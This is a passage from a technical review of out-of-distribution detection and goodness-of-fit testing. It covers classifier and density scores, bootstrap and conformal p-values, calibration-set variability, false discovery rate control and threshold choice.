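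The table shows some of their AUROC figures for single images.

| Training set | OOD images | Model | Typicality | Score statistic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | PixelCNN++ (with dropout) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | Glow (RMSProp) | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | Hierarchical VAE | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | PixelCNN++ (second model) | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
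| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Glow (RMSProp) | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Hierarchical VAE | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Glow (RMSProp) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Across five models on each of the first two pairs of datasets, the combination beat both of its parts in six of the ten cases and was at most about 0.05 below the better part in the other four. This makes it useful to an operator who has no OOD images and so can't tell which statistic will do better. The better one was usually the score on FashionMNIST and typicality on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where both statistics are weak, combining them hardly helped. The impossibility result implies that any such combination will miss some out-distributions.

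### Scores from image classifiers

Many detectors use a classifier already trained to label in-distribution images, rather than a density model. Some flag an image when the classifier's confidence in its top label is low. Others flag an image when its features, the numbers the network computes just before choosing a label, are far from those of the training images. A common measure of this is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the features vary and correlate.

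Li and colleagues argue that neither approach tests whether an image comes from a different distribution. Low confidence means that the classifier does not clearly favor one known label, and distant features mean that the image is unusual in the features a network learned for telling those labels apart. These scores can't test generative fit either, because an ordinary classifier doesn't define a density over images to compare with P.

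Their experiments show both approaches failing. In one, they trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.54. Confidence can make the opposite error and flag some in-distribution images as out-of-distribution. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects and could correctly have several labels. Classifiers assign low confidence to these photographs, and scores based on uncertainty separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

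Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both in-distribution and OOD images to find out how much information the features contain. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on a difficult set of new classes. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a nonlinear classifier might do better. They also found that keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowledge of Q.

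Larger training sets do not solve the problem of detecting OOD inputs. Some detectors measure epistemic uncertainty, the part of a classifier's uncertainty that comes from having limited data. This uncertainty would disappear with unlimited in-distribution data, even though the classifier could still receive OOD inputs.

One reply is that the operator may care less about where an image came from than about whether the classifier will label it correctly. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, set out the best score for each purpose. For detecting OOD inputs, it is the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x), which does not depend on the labels or on the classifier. For deciding when a classifier should abstain, it is the expected loss on that input. If all mistakes are equally bad, this is

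risk(x) = 1 − Pr(the predicted label is correct | x)

The two scores can differ in both directions. A photograph from a new camera may come from a different distribution and still be easy to label, so an operator worried about errors should accept it. The same operator should reject a blurry photograph from the original camera if it is impossible to label, even if it is in-distribution. The classifier's confidence is a reasonable score for this operator because it is a natural estimate of the probability that the label is correct.

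Paplhám and colleagues tested 14 methods of estimating uncertainty to see whether the same ones did well at different tasks. One task was to identify inputs on which a classifier does worse than the best possible predictor. On a version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 human labels per image, the ranking of methods on this task had a correlation of 0.96 with their ranking on abstaining from likely errors, but only 0.18 with their ranking on detecting similar OOD images and 0.04 with their ranking on detecting very different ones. On a dataset of faces labeled by apparent age, the correlations with OOD detection were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47.

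The reply works best for inputs whose correct label is one of the classifier's labels. For a new class of object, every available label is wrong, so the risk is 100 percent however confident the classifier is. Confidence is then a poor estimate of risk as well as a poor OOD score. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers with thresholds set to accept 95 percent of in-distribution images. At those thresholds, scores based on the classifiers' outputs also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of the OOD images.

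## How should p-values be computed and thresholds set?

A p-value shows where an observed score falls in a null distribution, which comes from a different source in each problem. A statistician testing a model's fit simulates it from the fitted model, P_θ, while an operator detecting out-of-distribution inputs estimates it from a calibration set of data from P that was not used in training. Both then count how many reference scores are at least as extreme as the observed one. As earlier examples showed, the sources are not interchangeable. Simulating from the model can give a detector the wrong false alarm rate, and calibrating a test of fit on real data hides misfit.

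### Simulated p-values for a test of fit

If other data supplied the model's parameters, the statistician simulates B datasets from the model, each as large as the real one, and computes the test statistic for all of them. With large values suspicious, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of simulated statistics at or above the observed one) / (B + 1)

More work is necessary if the parameters came from the same data as the test. *On Determining the Distribution of a Goodness-of-Fit Test Statistic* (2021) lists the steps of the usual method, the parametric bootstrap:

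1. Fit the model to the data.
2. Compute the statistic by comparing the data with the fitted model.
3. Simulate many datasets from the fitted model.
4. Fit the model again to each simulated dataset, and compare that dataset with its own fit.
5. Report the share of simulated statistics that exceed the observed one.

If we skip the refitting in step 4 and compare every simulated dataset with the original fit, the simulated statistics will be too large and the test will seldom reject. This is because the original curve was fitted to the observed data but not to the simulated data, and a fitted curve lies closer to its own data than a curve chosen in advance would.

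*On approximating the distributions of goodness-of-fit test statistics* (Capasso, Alessi and colleagues, 2008) measured the effect for a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation. The table shows the values each statistic must exceed for rejection at the 5 percent level, estimated from 10,000 simulated datasets of 5,000 observations each.

| Statistic | With refitting | Without refitting |
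|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov (D times √n) | 0.91 | 1.36 |
| Anderson–Darling | 0.76 | 2.51 |

The figures without refitting are essentially the standard ones for a model with known parameters. A statistician who used 1.36 for a fitted bell curve would reject a correct model about once in 10,000 tests instead of once in 20. A larger sample does not help, because the gap between the two columns stays about the same.

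Suppose the clinic from the earlier examples fits a bell curve to 500 men's heights, tests it on the same heights, and finds D = 0.05. If the clinic computes the p-value without refitting the curve to each simulated sample, it gets 0.16 and the curve passes. Refitting lowers the p-value to about 0.004.

The two versions also test different null hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that some bell curve describes men's heights if the model is refitted, and that one particular bell curve does if the model is fixed in advance.

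Refitting can be slow. *Composite Goodness-of-fit Tests with Kernels* (2021) estimates that a parametric bootstrap with b simulated datasets takes about b times as long as an alternative that fits the model only once. Few people have the compute to train a normalizing flow several hundred times, so the practical choice is to test the trained flow on held-out data, which requires no refitting.

Simulating p-values takes little compute for small models. *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory, 2026) tests models that predict a patient's risk of death. The test simulates new outcomes from the fitted model 199 times and refits the model each time, which takes about 15 seconds for 8,873 patients. With at least 100 patients, its measured rejection rate for correct models was within 0.25 percentage points of the nominal rate. The test is not exact, because it simulates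 from estimated parameters instead of the true ones, but it is exact when a hospital applies a published model to new patients without refitting it.

The bootstrap's simulated datasets follow the model even when the real data do not. *Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy* (2025) proves that, in large samples, the bootstrap still gives the distribution the statistic would have under a correct model. The test can therefore detect misfit by comparing the real data's statistic with that distribution.

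### Conformal p-values for a new input

An OOD detector needs the distribution of scores under P, which nobody can simulate from. The operator instead computes the scores of n calibration inputs and ranks the new input's score among them. If low scores are suspicious, as with density, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below the new one) / (n + 1)

If high scores are suspicious, the operator counts the calibration scores at or above the new one.

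The proof that this p-value is valid assumes only exchangeability. A sequence of random variables is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its joint distribution (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Independent draws from P are exchangeable, and so are their scores if the operator chose the score without using the calibration set.

Now suppose the new input also comes from P. There are n + 1 exchangeable scores, and if no two are equal, the new one is equally likely to be the lowest, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. If it is the r-th lowest, r − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so p = r/(n + 1). The p-value is thus equally likely to be any of 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1. For any threshold α between 0 and 1,

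Pr(p ≤ α) = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Ties can only raise the p-value, so the inequality still holds.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new input. An input from P has a one-in-a-hundred chance of scoring below all 99 scores in a calibration set, and without that 1 its p-value would then be zero.

For the same reason, the simulated p-value is exact when the model is fixed in advance. If the model is correct, the real dataset is one more draw from it, so the observed statistic and the simulated ones are exchangeable.

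The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it holds whether the score is the density under a flow that fits well, the density under one that fits badly, or a random number. Uniform p-values on real data are therefore not evidence that the model fits.

Suppose the clinic scores each record by its density under the bell curve and has 99 men's records for calibration. For a new record of 161.2 cm, six of the 99 have a density at or below the new one's. The conformal p-value is 7/100, close to the 0.067 that the accurate bell curve gave. If the clinic uses the mistaken standard deviation of 5 cm, the p-value from the curve falls to 0.005, but the conformal p-value is still 0.07 because the mistake doesn't change the order of the densities.

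Bomatter and colleagues expect a badly trained flow to make their detector miss more OOD inputs without raising its false alarm rate. However, as earlier examples showed, a worse fit does not always reduce power.

Exchangeability can fail in practice. Training images make a bad calibration set because a model that overfits them can make fresh images from P look unusual by comparison. Neighboring frames of a video are not independent, so a thousand frames from one drive may contain little more information than a few photographs. If a camera ages after calibration, its new images come from a slightly different distribution.

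### What one calibration set guarantees

The guarantee holds on average over both calibration sets and new inputs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this may not satisfy someone who will use a single calibration set for years. If that set's scores happen to be high, ordinary inputs will look suspicious for as long as the set is used.

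The size of this effect has an exact formula. For a threshold α and continuous scores, the false alarm rate that a given calibration set produces is a draw from a Beta distribution:

false alarm rate ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), where k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

The table applies it to a nominal rate of 5 percent.

| Calibration scores (n) | Smallest possible p-value | Range of actual false alarm rates for the middle 90 percent of calibration sets |
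|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 2.0% to 9.0% |
| 999 | 0.001 | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

The relative error is larger for stricter thresholds because fewer calibration scores lie beyond them. With 999 calibration scores and a nominal rate of 0.1 percent, the threshold is the lowest score. The actual rate then exceeds 0.3 percent for one calibration set in 20.

Bates and colleagues offer operators a stronger guarantee. They raise each p-value enough that, for at least 90 percent of calibration sets (or another share the operator chooses), the false alarm rate is at most α at every threshold α simultaneously. This adjustment lowers the test's power. With 1,000 calibration scores, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046.

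### Many inputs, one calibration set

Sharing a calibration set also makes the p-values of different inputs dependent. If the calibration scores happen to be high, every new input has fewer of them below it, so all the p-values tend to be too low. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the p-values of any two in-distribution inputs is 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration scores. When n is 1,000, this is only about 0.001, but the small correlations add up over many inputs.

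Bergamin and colleagues used Fisher's method to combine two statistics, but an operator can also use it to test whether a batch of m inputs contains any OOD inputs. X² then combines m p-values instead of two, and the operator compares it with a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. This comparison is correct only if the p-values are independent. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 3,000 new ones, there are about 4.5 million pairs of p-values, and their correlations make the variance of X² about four times as large as the test assumes, so its standard deviation is about twice as large.

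As a result, a test with a nominal error rate of 5 percent wrongly rejects 20.5 percent of the time when there are three times as many test points as calibration points. This is the limit Bates and colleagues derive for large samples. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the error rate is above 71 percent. Bates and colleagues also derive a correction, which for this ratio means averaging X² with its expected value, 2m, before comparing the result with the chi-squared distribution.

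The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates the dependence. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs (counted as zero if there are none). The operator chooses a limit α for this rate and sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest. The procedure then finds the largest k for which

k-th lowest p-value ≤ αk/m

and flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values. With 1,000 inputs and α = 0.10, for example, it flags at least 20 inputs if the 20th lowest p-value is at most 0.002.

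Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values have a kind of positive dependence under which this procedure still works. Roughly, a higher p-value for one in-distribution input never makes low p-values for the others more likely. The false discovery rate is then at most α times the share of inputs that are in-distribution.

This guarantee, too, is an average over calibration sets. In one simulation in *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026), the false discovery rate exceeded the 10 percent limit for 31 percent of calibration sets of size 1,000. The adjusted p-values of Bates and colleagues reduced that share to at most 2 percent. But with the adjustment set to hold for 90 percent of calibration sets, the share of OOD inputs detected fell from 56 percent to 0.1 percent. With 5,000 calibration scores, it fell only from 61 to 48 percent.

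Even for a fixed calibration set, the false discovery rate is an average over batches, so false alarms can make up a larger share of the detections in a single batch. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives simultaneous bounds on that share.

### Too few calibration scores to flag anything

With n calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so with fewer than 19 scores no detector can give an input a p-value of 0.05 or less, however strange the input is.

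The limit is stricter for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Hennhöfer and Preisach work through a case with 1,000 calibration scores, a batch of 1,000 inputs and α = 0.10. The lowest possible p-value, 1/1,001, is above the threshold αk/m for every k below 10, so the procedure flags either at least ten inputs or none. If the batch contains ten OOD inputs and the detector ranks them all below every calibration score, the procedure flags all ten. If there are only five such inputs, it flags them just 3.1 percent of the time, because enough in-distribution inputs must also have very low p-values. With 1,999 calibration scores, it would always flag all five.

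Because the procedure uses the whole batch, its decision about an input also depends on the other inputs. In another of their simulations, a single OOD input had a 75 percent chance of detection in a batch of 25 but only a 45 percent chance in a batch of 250. Replacing nine of the in-distribution inputs in the larger batch with OOD ones raised the original OOD input's chance to 70 percent, although its p-value did not change.

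Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, study a way to get p-values below the usual conformal minimum. If no scores tie, they replace each conformal p-value with a random number between it and the next lower possible value. For example, an input that scores below all 99 calibration scores gets a random p-value between 0 and 0.01. These p-values are exactly uniform for in-distribution inputs, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate. With them, the procedure can flag inputs even when the ordinary p-values could never be low enough.

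But randomization adds no information about P. An input slightly stranger than all 99 calibration inputs and one far stranger both get a random number from the same range. Deng and Fu show that giving the lowest random numbers to the most suspicious inputs can make the p-values invalid and push the false discovery rate above its limit. They conclude that randomization is generally no substitute for a larger calibration set.

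### Different null distributions for different inputs

A test's false alarm rate can be 5 percent overall but much higher or lower for particular kinds of input, as with the photographs with plain backgrounds discussed earlier. Lee and colleagues study this in object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a photograph and label them. The null hypothesis is that a box contains an object of a known class. The score measures how far the features inside the box are from those of the known classes, but it also depends on the size of the box and on whether the edge of the photograph cuts the box off.

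They illustrate the problem with equal numbers of small and large boxes. Among in-distribution boxes, the distance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 10 for small boxes and 0 for large ones. For OOD boxes of either size, the mean is 2 higher. A single threshold that flags 5 percent of all in-distribution boxes flags 10 percent of the small ones and practically none of the large ones. It catches 76 percent of small OOD boxes but no large ones, for an average of 38 percent. Separate thresholds that each flag 5 percent of in-distribution boxes of one size catch 64 percent of OOD boxes of both sizes. Comparing boxes only with others of the same size also raises the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.92.

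Lee and colleagues grouped boxes by size and by whether they touched the image border, then ranked each box only against in-distribution boxes in the same group. The table shows the lowest and highest false alarm rates across groups at a nominal 5 percent. BDD100K contains driving scenes, and PASCAL-VOC contains everyday photographs.

| Null distribution | False alarms, BDD100K | AUROC, BDD100K | False alarms, PASCAL-VOC | AUROC, PASCAL-VOC |
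|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all boxes | 0% to 36.6% | 0.94 | 0.05% to 20.1% | 0.74 |
| One per size | 3.4% to 36.2% | 0.96 | 2.5% to 6.3% | 0.92 |
| One per size and border contact | 2.6% to 5.3% | 0.96 | 0.8% to 7.4% | 0.92 |

The proof for conformal p-values applies within each group if the new box and that group's reference boxes are exchangeable. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability may not hold exactly, because their reference boxes come from the detector's training images and boxes in the same image depend on one another.

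Grouping leaves less calibration data for each p-value. A thousand scores split evenly among eight groups leave 125 for each, which raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.008. Grouping also prevents the detector from catching changes in how common the groups are. If a new camera produced only small boxes that were otherwise ordinary, their p-values within the group would still be uniform, even though the overall distribution of boxes was no longer P. An operator should therefore group by features whose frequency is allowed to change.

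Some features, such as time of day, have no natural groups. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, give the example of bicycle rentals, which peak around 8:00 and 18:00. A count that is normal at 8:00 may be strange at another time. Giving more weight to calibration data from similar times accounts for this but reduces the effective sample size. Wu and colleagues recover some of the lost sample size by also using the new inputs, weighted to allow for the OOD ones among them. The resulting p-values remain valid individually but lose the positive dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure relies on, so Wu and colleagues use a more elaborate procedure to control the false discovery rate.

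### Rare OOD inputs and false alarms

The right threshold depends partly on how common OOD inputs are, so an operator cannot choose it from valid p-values alone. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 inputs, or 100, are OOD. The table compares two thresholds for the same detector.

| False alarm rate | Power | True alarms | False alarms | Missed OOD inputs | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
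| 5% | 90% | 90 | 495 | 10 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 60 | about 10 | 40 | 86% |

With the first threshold, more than five out of six alarms are false, even though the detector catches 90 percent of OOD inputs and wrongly flags only 5 percent of in-distribution ones. This happens because in-distribution inputs are 99 times as common as OOD ones. If 10 percent of inputs were OOD, the same threshold would give 900 true alarms and 450 false ones per 10,000 inputs.

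AUROC is a poor guide here because it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Hennhöfer and Preisach compare two simulated detectors that both have an AUROC of 0.9. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, one detects 72 percent of OOD inputs and the other 37 percent. At 0.1 percent, the first detects 46 percent and the second less than 1 percent. When 5 percent of inputs are OOD and the false discovery rate is limited to 10 percent, the first detects about half of the OOD inputs and the second almost none.

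### Weighing false alarms against misses

The better threshold in the table depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The stricter one avoids about 485 false alarms but misses 30 more OOD inputs, so it does less harm overall unless a miss is more than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. For the food classifier in the first section, a missed selfie just gets labeled as food, so the stricter threshold is probably right. For a system that reads medical scans, a miss could harm a patient while a false alarm takes a few minutes of a doctor's time, so the looser one may be better. If 10 percent of inputs were OOD, the looser threshold would be better once a miss was more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

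If the operator knew everything, these considerations would combine into one rule, which adds costs to the comparison behind Bishop's density threshold. Let π be the share of inputs that are OOD, c_miss the cost of a miss and c_false the cost of a false alarm. Flagging x is worthwhile when

q(x)/p(x) > (1 − π) c_false / (π c_miss)

If 1 percent of inputs are OOD and the two errors are equally bad, the operator should flag an input only if it is more than 99 times as probable under Q as under P. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag any input that is more probable under Q than under P.

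The consequences of a false alarm are usually easier to estimate than those of a missed detection. Bates and colleagues mention a bank that flags unusual transactions. An employee has to review each flagged transaction and perhaps call the customer. If the bank's staff can handle 50 false alarms among 10,000 ordinary transactions, its false alarm rate can be at most 0.5 percent. The bank can set the threshold for that rate with in-distribution data alone.

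Controlling the false discovery rate is another way to limit wasted reviews, and it adapts to the number of OOD inputs even if the operator doesn't know that number. But it doesn't limit misses. As Hennhöfer and Preisach note, a detector that never flags anything satisfies any limit on the false discovery rate.

### Power depends on an unknown distribution

The 90 and 60 percent in the table are assumptions. An operator can estimate the false alarm rate from a calibration set, but not the power, because the set contains no inputs from Q. The impossibility result described earlier implies that any practical score has some out-distribution for which its power equals its false alarm rate, so knowing P and the score does not guarantee higher power.

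Counting alarms during use is not enough to determine how many inputs are OOD or what share of them the detector catches. Suppose 10,000 inputs produce 585 alarms at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, which is 85 more than expected if every input were in-distribution. That could mean that 1 percent of inputs are OOD and the detector catches 90 percent of them, or that 2 percent are OOD and it catches 47.5 percent. The excess is also hard to measure. With 999 calibration scores, the actual false alarm rate could easily be between 3.9 and 6.2 percent, or 390 to 620 false alarms per 10,000 in-distribution inputs.

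An operator can estimate power by testing the detector on examples of OOD inputs, such as photographs from another camera or records with deliberate errors. The estimate applies to other out-distributions only to the extent that they resemble these examples. Staff can also label a random sample of the inputs that passed to estimate how many OOD inputs the detector misses, although they may have to check hundreds to find one that is OOD.

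### The 5 percent convention

Neither goodness-of-fit testing nor OOD detection gives a reason to default to the conventional 5 percent level. In OOD detection, the operator tests every input, and the null hypothesis is true for most of them. A false alarm rate of 5 percent therefore means 50,000 false alarms per million in-distribution inputs. That is far too many for a bank, but it may be acceptable if a flagged input is only sent to a slower, more accurate classifier.

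In goodness-of-fit testing, the 5 percent level limits the risk of rejecting a model that exactly equals P, but hardly any fitted model does. Changing the level only trades the risk of keeping a bad model for the risk of discarding a useful one, so the statistician still has to decide how much misfit to tolerate.
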